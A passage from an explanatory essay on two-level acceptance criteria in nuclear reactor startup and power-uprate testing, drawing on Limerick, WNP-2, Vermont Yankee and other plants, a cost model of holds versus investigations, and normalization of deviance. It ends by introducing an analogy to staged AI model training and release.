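The power monitors have the same problem, because staff calibrate them against a calculation of heat output that can be wrong. If it could be off by 2 percent of rated power, a monitor set to match it exactly might read 2 points too low and fail the Level 1 criterion. Staff at WNP-2 could set the monitor 3 points high and stay well within the 7-point tolerance. With Clinton's 2-point tolerance, staff there could set it at most 2 points high.

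False alarms matter more at Level 1 because each one can stop the program. Perry Nuclear Power Plant guards against them when testing how pipes expand as they warm up. Pipes can stick and then jump, or move the wrong way at first, so the Level 1 limits do not apply until the vessel and piping are warm enough for meaningful readings. In some places, staff also disregard a reading outside the limit if only one of a pair of instruments shows it, because a pipe that is really stuck should disturb the readings at several points.

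Requiring two instruments to agree reduces false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 30 instruments, each with a 1 percent chance of a false reading, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26 percent. If the same instruments worked as 15 pairs and both in a pair had to agree, the chance would be about 0.15 percent, as long as their errors were independent. But a pair with one dead instrument could miss a real obstruction.

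A false alarm at Level 2 mostly takes up staff time. Several of WNP-2's water-level indicators missed their Level 2 tolerance, partly because staff took the readings over too long a period while the level was fluctuating.

### Why some tests have one level or none

WNP-2's core performance test has only Level 1 criteria. They limit reactor power and the heat load on the fuel, and most of the limits come from the Technical Specifications. The fuel can operate anywhere within these limits, so there is no particular expected value on which to base a Level 2 criterion.

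The calibration of the local power range monitors, the individual neutron detectors inside the core, has only a Level 2 criterion, which requires each reading to be within 10 percent of its calculated value. The Washington Public Power Supply System bypassed two detectors during this calibration, one because it had failed and one because its readings drifted. The system can work without some of its detectors, so one bad reading is no reason to stop the power increase.

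During Test Condition 2, WNP-2's test of the control rod sequence had no criteria at either level. The crew withdrew rods in the planned order up to about 45 percent power and judged that the core responded satisfactorily. At Perry Nuclear Power Plant, the corresponding test has Level 1 criteria earlier in startup, for the sensitive monitors that operators rely on when the reactor first approaches criticality. The monitors must register at least 0.7 counts per second, with a signal at least twice as strong as the noise. By 45 percent power, operators use other monitors.

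The criteria can also change with power within one test. When WNP-2's crew tripped the generator at 25 percent power, the test had only Level 2 criteria, including one that the reactor must not scram. The bypass valves could take all the steam at that power, so the trip put much less stress on the plant than a trip at higher power. The Level 1 limits on pressure and valve timing began to apply at the next test condition.

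### Why two levels can cost less than one

A simple cost model shows when a middle response is worth having. The numbers are invented for illustration, and General Electric did not necessarily set its criteria this way. Suppose a test result misses a criterion, with probability *p* that a real fault caused the miss. If the fault is real and the crew carries on, it will cost 1,000 units. A hold costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. Investigating while testing continues costs 1 and prevents half of the loss on average, because engineers sometimes find the fault too late.

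The expected costs are:

- Ignore the miss: 1,000*p*
- Investigate and continue: 1 + 500*p*
- Hold: 20

Investigating has a lower expected loss than ignoring the miss when 1 + 500*p* < 1,000*p*, or when *p* is above 1/500 (0.2 percent). A hold has a lower expected loss than investigating when 20 < 1 + 500*p*, or when *p* is above 19/500 (3.8 percent). Between those two probabilities, it is best to investigate and continue.

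If the crew could only ignore a miss or hold, it would switch from ignoring to holding at a probability of 2 percent, where both cost 20. Investigating costs 11 at that probability. The saving of 9 is the largest at any probability, and it falls to zero at 0.2 and 3.8 percent.

Sorting the misses in advance can also lower the total cost. Suppose there are 100 misses, 90 with a 1 percent chance of being a real fault and 10 with a 10 percent chance. Holding for every miss would cost 2,000 units, and investigating every miss without a hold would cost 1,050. Putting the 90 in Level 2 and the 10 in Level 1 would cost 740. A crew could in principle do equally well by judging each miss as it came up, but it would have to estimate the probabilities in the middle of a test, often with a schedule to keep.

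In general terms, let *L* be the cost of the fault, *H* the cost of a hold, *I* the cost of an investigation and *a* the share of the loss that an investigation prevents. The thresholds are:

- Investigate when *p* is above *I* / (*aL*)
- Hold when *p* is above (*H* − *I*) / ((1 − *a*)*L*)

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Investigate above | Hold above |
|---|---|---|
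| None | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Fault costs 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| Hold costs 40 | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Investigation costs 5 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Investigation prevents 90 percent of the loss | 0.11% | 19% |
| Investigation prevents 10 percent of the loss | 1.0% | 2.1% |

A middle level is worthwhile only if *I* is less than *aH*. With the original costs, an investigation must prevent more than 5 percent of the loss. If it prevents less, engineers learn too little in time to act, and the crew should either hold or carry on. The model also assumes that a hold always works. If a hold prevented only 90 percent of the loss, the threshold for holding would rise from 3.8 to about 4.8 percent.

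The cost of the fault is probably the hardest input to estimate, and underestimating it can cost more than overestimating it. Suppose engineers think a fault would cost 1,000 when it would really cost 10,000. At a probability of 3 percent, they would investigate and continue, at an expected cost of 151, when a hold would have cost 20. If they instead think it would cost 10,000 when it would really cost 1,000, then at a probability of 1 percent they would hold, at a cost of 20, when investigating and continuing would have had an expected cost of 6. In this model, an unnecessary hold never costs more than 20, while the cost of wrongly continuing grows with the cost of the fault. Engineers who are unsure how bad a fault could be therefore have a reason to put the criterion in Level 1.

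## What a hold requires and how it ends

A hold usually costs the owner far more than an investigation does, so the rules for ending a hold matter as much as the rules for starting one. In Run B of the hypothetical pump test, the pump delivered 560 gallons a minute, below the Level 1 minimum of 600. Several people have to act before power can be raised again.

### Noticing the miss and choosing where to hold

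Under Limerick's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (2006), each test has a director who coordinates the work and records any test exceptions, which are departures from the test's criteria or written procedure. The director of Run B could read the flow from a recorder within minutes. But a decay ratio or a peak stress must be calculated, and reviewers may not find a missed criterion until days after the test. Until then, the crew may go on testing when the plant should be on hold.

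The operators on shift are responsible for putting the plant in a safe state, and they can stop any test to do so. They can reasonably stay at the current power level if the licence allows it, the plant has already run well there, and no accident at that level would require the performance that the test failed to show.

Run B might meet the last condition at moderate power. Decay heat is roughly proportional to the power the reactor has been running at, so a pump with 93 percent of the required flow could keep up with the decay heat from about 93 percent power. If the crew ran the test at 41 percent, as at WNP-2, the shortfall alone would be no reason to reduce power. But nobody yet knows why the flow was low. If a steam valve is sticking, the pump could deliver much less than 560 gallons a minute at the next start. The Technical Specifications also limit how long a plant may run without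 this pump, typically to about two weeks.

The choice is different when a plant misses a criterion in a turbine trip from high power. The scram has already shut the reactor down, so the operators need to know how far they may raise power again. If the plant met its Level 1 criteria in a trip from 50 percent power and missed them in one from 75 percent, 50 percent would be the easier level to justify under Perry's rule about earlier testing.

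Some faults require a shutdown whether the criterion is Level 1 or Level 2. In November 1985, Limerick's operators shut down the reactor to replace four neutron detectors. In January 1986, they scrammed it by hand from 25 percent power to find out why a turbine control valve had not closed fully. Shutting down has its own risks, though, since one of Limerick's four unplanned scrams happened during a restart.

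### Repair, reanalysis and retest

Staff at Limerick wrote a test exception report for each exception, describing the exception, its resolution and any further work. An exception was resolved once they had decided what to do about it, and closed once they had done everything the decision required.

They also had to report any failure to meet an acceptance criterion to the organization responsible for the design, which had to respond. For Run B, engineers would probably check the flow meter first, and then the turbine's speed control and steam supply. They could resolve the exception by raising the flow to 600 gallons a minute or by showing that a lower flow is enough. The crew could not lower the limit on its own, because changing a criterion required a revised design document or the designers' agreement.

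After a repair, the crew repeats the test. At Limerick, the procedures for authorizing a repair also identified the retest, and the job stayed on a list of outstanding work until staff had completed both. The retest should cover more than the criterion the plant missed. If technicians fix Run B by making the turbine accelerate faster, its speed might overshoot by more than the 5 percent that Level 2 allows. Some retests also have to be done at the power level where the plant failed. Before the crew can repeat a turbine trip from 75 percent power, managers have to let the reactor return to that level without knowing whether the repair worked.

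A retest provides less new information when engineers resolve a miss by reanalysis. If they show that 550 gallons a minute is enough, Run B has already passed, and another run would only check whether the pump performs consistently. The decision then depends on the calculation, as it did when General Electric's engineers accepted the fast drop in recirculation flow at WNP-2.

A repair can also change the design, so that the old criterion no longer fits. In 2007, NRC staff asked how the tests for the Economic Simplified Boiling Water Reactor (ESBWR), a successor to the ABWR, would take account of design changes that engineers made on site. Kinsey (2007), in *Response to Portion of NRC Request for Additional Information Letter No. 97*, replied for GE Hitachi that the future owner's quality assurance program would control this. The company added a requirement that the owner's startup manual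 identify the process for resolving test failures, but left the process to the owner.

At Limerick, the director's records then went to the Plant Operations Review Committee. Its chairman could recommend that the crew repeat the whole test, that the results remain unacceptable until staff resolved some or all of the exceptions, or that the plant manager accept the results "with or without exceptions". The plant manager made the final decision.

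### The path after a Level 2 miss

Run A of the pump test had a decay ratio of 0.40 against a Level 2 limit of 0.25. The director records this miss the same way as Run B's, and staff write the same kind of report. The two cases differ in what the operators then decide to do with the plant.

| | Run B (misses Level 1) | Run A (misses Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | Operators hold or reduce it | Operators may continue as planned |
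| Other tests | Only those compatible with the hold | As planned, unless managers decide otherwise |
| Investigation | Engineers look for the cause of the low flow | Engineers check the measurement and the prediction |
| Retest | Crew must repeat the relevant tests | Limerick's definition does not require one |
| Before the next plateau | Staff must resolve the exception | Staff must resolve the exception |

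After Run A, engineers may retune the controller or, under rules like the ABWR's, explain why a ratio of 0.40 is acceptable. A Level 2 miss still unresolved at the end of the plateau can also stop the power increase.

### Limerick's plateau reviews

Philadelphia Electric Company held a review after fuel loading, another after heatup, and one at the end of each plateau from A to D. Before each review, staff had to run or defer every test scheduled for that stage, finish the analyses, get approval for the results and all changes to the test procedures, and resolve every test exception. A master procedure listed the tests for each stage and served as the main record that staff had met these conditions.

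| Stage | Testing ended | Review completed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading and zero power | 22 December 1984 | 29 December | Heatup, 30 December |
| Heatup and retests | 17 April 1985 | 31 July | Test Condition 1, 10 August |
| Plateau A | 16 August | 21 August | Test Condition 2, 22 August |
| Plateau B | 16 September | 23 September | Test Condition 3, 24 September |
| Plateau C | 14 November | 15 November | Test Condition 5, 26 November |
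| Plateau D | 29 January 1986 | 31 January | Commercial operation, 1 February |

In four of the six cases, the next step came the day after the review, so a slower review could have delayed the program. The review of Plateau C ended a day after the crew tripped the turbine from 75 percent power. Reviewers may have approved most of the earlier results by then, but they had little time to study that trip. The quick review did not make the next tests start any sooner, because the plant then had two short outages for repairs.

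An exception could be resolved without being closed. For example, staff might decide to replace a worn part at the next outage, and the exception would stay open until they had replaced it. At the plateau review, staff evaluated such exceptions and carried them into later stages, so they raised the power with known work still to do. If they had needed to close every exception first, an undelivered spare part or an uncorrected drawing could have stopped the whole program.

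Exceptions that seem minor one at a time can be serious together. In the earlier cost model, a miss with a 1 percent chance of hiding a real fault costs 6 units to investigate while testing continues, and a hold costs 20. Four such misses would cost 24 units, so a hold would be cheaper if it could clear all four. With ten misses, the chance that at least one hides a fault is nearly 10 percent, assuming they are independent. A plateau review lets staff consider the open exceptions as a group, but Limerick's rules do not limit how many they can carry over.

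The carry-over rule also did not distinguish between levels. A Level 1 miss requires a retest "following resolution", while the review required only resolution. Read literally, the two rules could have let the crew move to the next plateau before repeating a failed Level 1 test. That would defeat the purpose of the hold, so the retest presumably had to come first, but it would be safer for the rules to state this explicitly.

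Deferred tests raise a similar problem, because the plant proceeds without the evidence the tests were meant to provide. Limerick's second reactor was scheduled to undergo its full-power turbine trip test only after entering commercial operation.

### Who can end a hold

The owner ends a hold, which at Limerick meant the review committee and the plant manager. The vendor has a strong position because it knows the design and must agree to changes in its criteria. But in the ABWR arrangement described in *Specific Information to be Included in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, the vendor's approval of a result is not enough to let the plant proceed. (In 1991, General Electric left it to the future owner to say exactly who approves the next plateau.)

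The NRC can order a plant to stop, but the plant does not normally need the agency's consent for each increase in power. The NRC says that its staff's examination of a test procedure "does not constitute approval".

| Decision | Who makes it | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel in an ABWR | NRC | Approves it after verifying the ITAAC |
| Going above 5 percent power at Limerick | NRC | Issues the full-power licence |
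| Approving test procedures | Plant management | Examines a selection |
| Resolving a missed criterion | Owner, with the designers | Inspects a sample |
| Going to the next plateau | Owner's designated staff | Inspects the process |
| Changing the Technical Specifications | NRC | Approves a licence amendment |

If engineers can resolve a miss only by changing a licence limit, the owner needs the NRC's approval before the hold can end. A miss that concerns only the fuel warranty or a design specification would not usually require that approval.

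### Changing the tests themselves

The owner can also avoid a miss by changing the test. Under Limerick's rules, the test director could make a minor change on the spot if it clearly preserved the test's purpose. A licensed senior operator had to initial the change, and the committee reviewed it afterwards with the results. A major change, one that altered the purpose, needed the same approval as the original procedure before the crew could run that part of the test. The director could also waive a prerequisite "to expedite testing" if the effect on the test was small and definable.

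Dropping a whole test changed the program that the company had described to the NRC. Once the company had its full-power licence, it could do this under 10 CFR 50.59. In 1985, that rule allowed a change without prior NRC approval unless it altered the Technical Specifications or raised an "unreviewed safety question", for example by making an accident more likely.

The company used this freedom to delete a test of the main steam system, the turbine and the plant's dynamic response. It later deleted two smaller tests, one of the system that cleans the reactor water and one of the automatic slowdown of the recirculation pumps. In each case, it decided that other tests already met the requirements of Regulatory Guide 1.68. That is a reasonable ground if the other tests cover the same behaviour, but the company was judging the adequacy of its own program.

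Limerick's valve-closure test is harder to assess. On 18 December 1985, the crew closed all the main steam isolation valves at 91.7 percent power, below both the safety analysis report's figure of about 100 percent and the 95 percent minimum for Test Condition 6. Closing the valves at lower power interrupts less steam, so the pressure surge should be smaller. If engineers predicted the surge from the actual power, as at Perry, the test could still show whether their model was right, but it gave only indirect evidence about full power. Two weeks later, a turbine trip from 99 percent power tested the plant's response to a similar surge, though not the closure of these valves.

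The company reported this change in a letter dated 4 March 1986, eleven weeks after the test, although it was supposed to report changes within a month. The month may have run from a later formal decision to accept the test, but the company did not explain the timing in its report. By then the plant had been in commercial operation for more than a month, so the NRC could not use the letter to question the change before the program ended.

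The current NRC guide lists this test at 100 percent power and gives owners the option of justifying a lower level only for pressurized water reactors. The ESBWR's test chapter is also stricter than Limerick's full-power licence. It says licence conditions will require NRC approval before any major change to a power ascension test of equipment the guide covers.

### Normalization of deviance

Staff may come to expect exceptions if there is a process for accepting them. After a plant has gone to higher power with several exceptions open and without harm, the next one looks less alarming, particularly if a review is holding up the schedule.

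The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after hot gas escaped past the rubber rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The original design did not allow for any erosion of these rings. When engineers found erosion on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they tested damaged rings and concluded that a ring could lose even more material and still seal. They accepted the erosion, and when it recurred on later flights, they found reasons to accept it again.

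Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the safety rules before the accident, contrary to the popular explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Engineers documented and analysed the erosion, and formal reviews accepted it as a known risk. In her account, the schedule mattered mainly because it shaped what people thought was reasonable. Her account is therefore a serious objection to Limerick's scheme, which also relied on staff to record a deviation, analyse it and decide whether to go on.

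NASA had something like a Level 1 hold. In July 1985, after worse damage to the rings, the manager of the booster program imposed a formal constraint on launches, but he waived it for each of the next six flights. In December, the company that made the boosters asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a better joint.

A reactor startup lasts months rather than years, and most tests happen only a few times, which should give the staff of one plant less opportunity to get used to a particular deviation. That risk may be greater for a vendor that starts up many similar plants, because once analysis has cleared a missed limit at one plant, engineers at the next have a precedent. Limerick's reviewers had to consider test experience from similar reactors, which could alert them to a recurring fault or reassure them that the fault was normal.

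The burden of proof also differs. On the night before Challenger's launch, the booster company's engineers advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers reversed the recommendation. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. After a Level 1 miss, the people who want to continue have to show that the plant meets the criterion. After a Level 2 miss, testing can go on unless someone makes a case for stopping, so normalization seems more likely there.

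Retests are the most direct protection, because they can reveal a failed repair whatever the staff have come to believe. But a single retest is weak evidence about an intermittent fault. A pump that still fails one start in ten will pass a single retest 90 percent of the time. It would take 29 successful starts in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence. Also, if engineers have relaxed the limit, the plant can pass the retest without having improved.

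The review committee includes people who did not run the test and may question a convenient explanation. Its members still work at the plant, though, and Limerick's plant manager was responsible for the whole test program and for approving the results. NRC's *Startup Testing for ABWR*, a procedure for its inspectors, describes a typical committee of the plant superintendent and the site managers of the reactor vendor and the architect-engineer, or their representatives. All three organizations want the plant finished. They are also likely to see the same analysis, so a mistake in it could mislead them all.

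NRC inspectors do not share that interest in the schedule. According to the same procedure, they read the plant's logs daily, attend review committee meetings about every two weeks, and check that management has accepted each resolution and that the crew has finished any retests. A 2019 NRC inspection procedure likewise calls for test procedures that explain how to record deficiencies, resolutions and retests. The ABWR procedure also warns that results may indicate a problem when taken together, even if each is within expectations. Separate exception reports can hide such a pattern.

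But inspectors see only part of the work. The NRC estimates about 350 hours of direct inspection for an ABWR's startup tests, or roughly nine working weeks for one person, and the crew does not have to delay a test until the inspector arrives. For one class of tests, inspectors review half in full and check a quarter of the data sheets in those, or about one sheet in eight overall. They do some of their own technical analysis, but much of their work is to confirm that staff documented, reviewed and approved each decision. By Vaughan's account, such a check would have found little wrong with most of NASA's decisions about the O-rings.

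## How power uprates and other reactor designs grade deviations

A boiling water reactor may go through a second power ascension years after its startup tests, if the NRC allows its owner to run it above its originally licensed power. According to the NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006), owners can raise power by up to about 7 percent without major changes to the plant. Larger increases, called extended power uprates, had reached 20 percent by 2006.

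Some owners use Level 1 and Level 2 limits in these ascents too, but breaching them leads to different actions than in the original startup. At Vermont Yankee, a boiling water reactor, operators had to stop raising power after a Level 2 breach and normally had to reduce it after a Level 1 breach.

The NRC expects the owner to repeat the startup tests that it originally ran at 80 percent power or more, or to justify leaving them out. The owner can base the justification on computer models or on experience at similar plants. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which owns the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, planned to adjust the original acceptance criteria for the higher power. But in its *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2005), TVA argued against repeating the turbine trip and the closure of all the main steam isolation valves. If an owner omits such tests, the measurements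 taken while raising the reactor to the higher power matter more.

### From metal stress to a limit curve

Steam leaves the core of a boiling water reactor with water droplets in it. The steam dryer, a large metal structure at the top of the reactor vessel, removes most of them. An uprate makes the steam flow faster. Power Magazine describes how steam flowing past openings in the pipes can produce sound waves strong enough to damage the dryer, as happened after some earlier uprates. The dryer has no safety function, but a piece that broke off could hit equipment that has one.

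*Technical Specification Proposed Change No. 263* (2005), from Vermont Yankee's owner, Entergy, sets out a monitoring plan for raising the reactor's heat output from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The plan's limits are based on metal fatigue, in which prolonged vibration can crack metal at a stress that would do no harm if it occurred only once. For the steam dryer, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code allows an alternating stress of 13,600 pounds per square inch for 100 billion cycles. Entergy based Level 1 on that figure and Level 2 on 80 percent of it, or 10,880.

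At 200 cycles a second, the dryer would take about 16 years to complete 100 billion cycles. Entergy's *Technical Specification Proposed Change No. 263* (2004), an earlier draft of the plan, called continuous vibration at that rate very improbable.

Entergy planned to calculate the stress on the dryer from strain gauge readings on the four main steam lines, rather than measure it directly. The gauges detect how far the pipe walls stretch as the pressure inside fluctuates. A stretch of one part in a million corresponds to about 3.9 pounds per square inch. An acoustic model calculates the pressure on the dryer from the pressure in the pipes, and a structural model calculates the resulting stress. Engineers can work backwards from the allowable stress to find the largest pressure fluctuation the dryer can tolerate at each frequency. These values form a limit curve, which varies with frequency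 because a small fluctuation near one of the dryer's natural frequencies can cause more stress than a larger one at another frequency.

Entergy calculated that the maximum stress at the original full power was about 25 percent of the allowable value, or 3,400 pounds per square inch. If stress rose in proportion to load, the load would have to grow to 3.2 times its original value to reach Level 2 and to four times that value to reach Level 1. At Dresden, a plant in Illinois, the calculated peak load on a dryer rose by about 75 percent with the plant's uprate. The same increase at Vermont Yankee would give a stress of about 6,000 pounds per square inch.

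That margin may be less comfortable than it looks, because a new resonance could raise the load much more at one frequency and the estimate depends on the acoustic model. Entergy's contractor tested the model by predicting the loads on a small-scale dryer without seeing the measured values. NRC staff had reason to be cautious, because they had concluded in 2004 that an earlier analysis, based on measurements from other plants, did not adequately show that the dryer would stay intact.

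The plan also sets limits on moisture carryover, the share of liquid water in the steam. A cracked dryer lets more water through, so rising moisture may indicate existing damage, while the pressure readings can give a warning before damage occurs. Moisture above 0.1 percent breaches the Level 2 limit, and above 0.35 percent it breaches the Level 1 limit.

If engineers decide that a moisture reading above 0.1 percent is acceptable, the Level 2 limit becomes 50 percent above the average of the previous three measurements. This catches a sudden rise but can miss a gradual one. If moisture had been steady at 0.12 percent and then grew by a fifth each day, it would pass 0.35 percent on the sixth day without breaching the new limit, because the average would rise too.

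### What the operators had to do after a breach

After a Level 2 breach, Entergy's operators were to promptly stop raising power. They could hold power steady while engineers assessed whether the plant could increase power further without exceeding Level 1.

After a Level 1 breach, the operators had two hours to return to a power level that had already proved acceptable. They could skip the reduction if an engineering evaluation concluded that it was safe to stay at the current power or keep raising it. Within 24 hours of the breach, staff had to measure the moisture again and evaluate the dryer's structural integrity. If that evaluation supported continued operation, the operators could resume raising power in steps of about 24 megawatts instead of 40. Otherwise, they had another 24 hours to shut the reactor down. Engineers also had 30 days to calculate how much of the dryer's fatigue life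 the vibration had used.

This is stricter than the Level 1 response in an original startup, which allows the plant to stay at its present power if that is a suitable hold condition. The stricter response makes sense because a dryer that vibrates too much keeps losing fatigue life while the plant holds at the same power. In the hypothetical Run B, by contrast, the emergency pump delivered too little water, which would matter only if the plant needed the pump.

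At 200 cycles a second, the dryer goes through 1.4 million cycles within the two-hour deadline and 121 million in a week. If the stress were high enough that the metal could endure only 100 million cycles, two hours would use 1.4 percent of its life, but a week would use all of it. Entergy planned to spend at least a week at each plateau, so without a separate deadline for Level 1, the dryer could crack during a routine hold.

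Missing data could also require a power reduction. If staff had no valid strain readings from at least three of the four steam lines, the operators had to return within two hours to a power level where they already had data. If staff could not determine the moisture within 24 hours of reaching a plateau, the operators had another 12 hours to go back. Limerick's general definitions of Level 1 and Level 2 have no equivalent rule for a failed measurement.

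The plant's general manager had to approve each increase to the next plateau, 5 percent of the original power higher, whether or not there had been a breach. Staff had to make the data available to the NRC's resident inspector at each plateau and send the agency a report within 60 days of finishing the tests. The plan did not set a separate deadline for telling the NRC about a breach.

### Four levels reduced to two

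Entergy's December 2004 draft had four levels, with Level 4 as the normal range and Level 1 as the most serious limit. For some moisture readings, the response was stricter than in the two-level plan that replaced it in March 2005:

| Moisture carryover | December 2004 draft | March 2005 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 percent | Pause, with an evaluation within 12 hours or a power reduction | Pause until an evaluation supports going higher |
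| 0.25 percent | Reduce power within two hours, unless an evaluation supports staying | Pause until an evaluation supports going higher |
| 0.40 percent | Reduce power within two hours | Reduce power within two hours, unless an evaluation supports staying |

Two levels are easier for a shift crew to apply than four, but Entergy also gave its engineers more discretion. Having fewer levels does not explain why a reading of 0.40 percent should no longer always require a reduction. For the pressure data, the draft's most serious limit was a fatigue usage factor of 1, which is also a Level 1 limit in WNP-2's original startup test for vibration inside the vessel. The March plan made Level 1 a limit on stress, which operators can check with the hourly pressure readings instead of waiting for a fatigue calculation.

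### The conditions in Vermont Yankee's licence

The NRC approved the uprate on 2 March 2006 and added its own requirements. *Issuance of Amendment Re* (Ennis, 2006) required Entergy to stop for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the original power. Each time, Entergy had to send the NRC its evaluation of the dryer and then wait 96 hours after the agency's project manager confirmed receiving it, so each hold lasted about five days or more. NRC staff could object during the wait, but Entergy did not need their explicit approval to continue.

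If any peak in the strain gauge data exceeded the limit curve, the operators had to return to a power level where it did not. The condition had no exception for a favourable engineering evaluation. Before raising power again, Entergy had to resolve the uncertainties in its analysis and give the NRC documentation that the dryer was still sound. The condition set no deadline for the reduction, but the licence also required Entergy to take the actions in its monitoring plan.

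A less serious warning only paused the power increase. Every hour, operators had to check either the water-level instruments or the vibration sensors on the steam pipes. If these showed a resonance growing along with the strain readings, Entergy had to stop raising power until it had documented the dryer's condition and informed the NRC.

The licence also restricted Entergy's freedom to revise a limit it had reached. If a signal came close to the curve, engineers had to recalculate the loads and set a new curve from the new measurements. This could correct a poor model, but it could also make an unwelcome result acceptable. Entergy therefore needed the NRC's approval before loosening any Level 1 criterion or the method for calculating the stress curves at either level. The Level 2 moisture limit had less protection because Entergy could change it, like the rest of the plan, under the industry's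 own guidance.

Entergy had 90 days from the amendment to resolve the uncertainties in the dryer analysis. If it did not, it had to return Vermont Yankee to its original power. At Limerick, by contrast, staff could carry an open exception from one plateau to the next, with no overall time limit in the general rules. Entergy also had to inspect the Vermont Yankee dryer during three refuelling outages, and the monitoring requirements continued for at least one full operating cycle.

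### One set of limits at Browns Ferry

*Proposed Technical Specification Markups* contains the licence wording proposed in 2015 for raising the power of Browns Ferry Unit 1 from 3,458 to 3,952 megawatts, in steps of no more than 5 percent of the starting power. The wording has a single set of criteria for the steam dryer. If the strain gauges show a resonance and the strains or vibrations exceed the criteria, the operators have to stop raising power until an analysis gives acceptable results, but they do not have to reduce it.

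As at Vermont Yankee, TVA would have to wait at each hold point for 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receiving its evaluation before raising power further. NRC staff could end the wait early by telling TVA that they had no objection.

TVA replaced the dryers at Browns Ferry with a much stronger design. The added margin may be why a pause seemed enough, though a limit based on allowable stress should already account for the dryer's strength. NRC's *Browns Ferry, Units 1, 2, and 3 Approved Power Uprate Application Information* lists revised limit curves and licence conditions from October 2016, so the wording may have changed before approval.

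| Rule | Power after a breach | Time limit | Before power can rise again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick startup, Level 1 | Hold at a suitable level | None in the general definition | Engineers resolve the miss and the crew retests |
| Limerick startup, Level 2 | May continue to rise within the plateau | None in the general definition | Staff resolve the exception before the next plateau |
| Vermont Yankee plan, Level 1 | Return to an earlier level, unless an evaluation supports staying | Two hours | An evaluation supports continued operation, and the steps become smaller |
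| Vermont Yankee plan, Level 2 | Stay at the present level | "Promptly" | An evaluation supports going higher |
| Vermont Yankee licence, limit curve | Return to a level within the curve | None in this condition | Entergy gives the NRC evidence that the dryer is sound |
| Browns Ferry proposal | Stay at the present level | None | An analysis gives acceptable results |

Vermont Yankee's Level 2 response is close to Limerick's Level 1 response because both stop the ascent until engineers deal with the problem. A stress of 11,500 pounds per square inch would breach the Level 2 limits for both Vermont Yankee's dryer and the parts inside WNP-2's reactor vessel. WNP-2 could continue testing while engineers calculated the fatigue usage, but Vermont Yankee would have to stop its ascent. People comparing the two plants would need to know the required response as well as the level.

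Part of the reason is probably that the ascents had different purposes. An original startup includes dozens of tests, and stopping for every unexpected result could prevent the crew from gathering the information they need. An uprate starts from a power level at which the plant has run for years. The owner can return to that level and keep selling electricity, so pausing or reducing power costs less than in a plant that has never reached full power.

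### Pressurized water reactors

In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and heat from that water makes steam in a separate circuit. Westinghouse, which designed most American pressurized water reactors, does not generally use General Electric's Level 1 and Level 2 labels. Many Westinghouse-designed plants nevertheless have two grades of criteria for the physics tests after refuelling, with "review" criteria for agreement with predictions and "acceptance" criteria based on the safety analysis.

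Westinghouse's standard Technical Specifications also grade the response to a deviation, although each limit has its own rule. If the core's reactivity differs too much from the prediction, the owner typically has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis and set any restrictions on operation. The reactor can keep running during that time. If the owner cannot justify continued operation, the operators have six hours to shut the reactor down. The re-evaluation resembles a Level 2 response, but its deadline makes it stricter than Limerick's general rule.

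Other limits tie the size of the power reduction to the size of the deviation. The quadrant power tilt ratio compares the quarter of the core producing the most power with the average quarter, and its usual limit is 1.02. Above that limit, operators have two hours to reduce power by at least 3 percent of the rated value for every 1 percent by which the ratio exceeds 1.00. At a ratio of 1.04, they would have to reduce power from 100 percent to 88 percent or less. If the highest local heat output in the fuel exceeds its limit, they have 15 minutes to reduce power by 1 percent for each 1 percent of excess.

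Under a two-level scheme, a result just above a limit can get the same response as one far above it. A proportional rule reduces that problem, though a small jump remains. No power reduction is required at a tilt ratio of 1.02, but a reduction of about 6 percent is required at 1.021. Proportional rules work here because lowering the power reduces the heat in the most heavily loaded part of the core fairly predictably, but it is not obvious how to write one for a pump that fails to start.

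### The ESBWR and the BWRX-300

The startup tests for the ESBWR, which relies on natural circulation instead of recirculation pumps, use General Electric's distinction between design values and expected performance but not the labels "Level 1" and "Level 2". According to GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *ESBWR Design Control Document* (2010), the owner's startup manual must describe the categories, explain how the test procedures will distinguish them, and specify the response when a criterion is not met.

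In Clinton's shutdown margin test, the required margin was a Level 1 criterion and the predicted point of criticality was a Level 2 criterion. The ESBWR design document lists both under the single heading "Criteria", so if a reactor had enough margin but missed the prediction, the crew would not be able to tell from the document whether they could continue.

GE Hitachi issued this text in December 2010, a month after the ABWR edition that labels its startup criteria by level. The NRC's 1991 complaint that the types of criteria were unclear would therefore apply better to the newer reactor than to the ABWR. The company described the tests only in general terms because it expected the details to change, and NRC staff would still see the detailed procedures before fuel loading. But owners could still sort the same criteria differently, so they might respond differently to the same result on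 identical reactors.

The BWRX-300 is a smaller design that GE Hitachi developed from the ESBWR. In April 2025, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licensed Ontario Power Generation to build the first one at its Darlington site. The company needs a separate licence to operate it, so no BWRX-300 has yet been tested against its startup criteria.

Canada's regulator has been more directly involved in power increases than the NRC usually is. When Ontario Power Generation restarted refurbished reactors of an older type at Darlington, it needed the regulator's consent to load fuel, leave the shutdown state, exceed 1 percent power and exceed 35 percent power. If the regulator uses similar hold points for the BWRX-300, an owner that believes it has resolved a missed criterion may still have to convince the regulator before raising power.

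## Two levels of criteria for training and releasing AI models

Companies that develop large AI models also work in stages. They first train a model to predict text, usually with more computing power than its predecessor. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards good results. The developers then test the model and release it to their own staff, then to selected customers, and then to the public. Each increase in training or in the number of users is a scale step, and before each one somebody has to decide whether the results so far are good enough.

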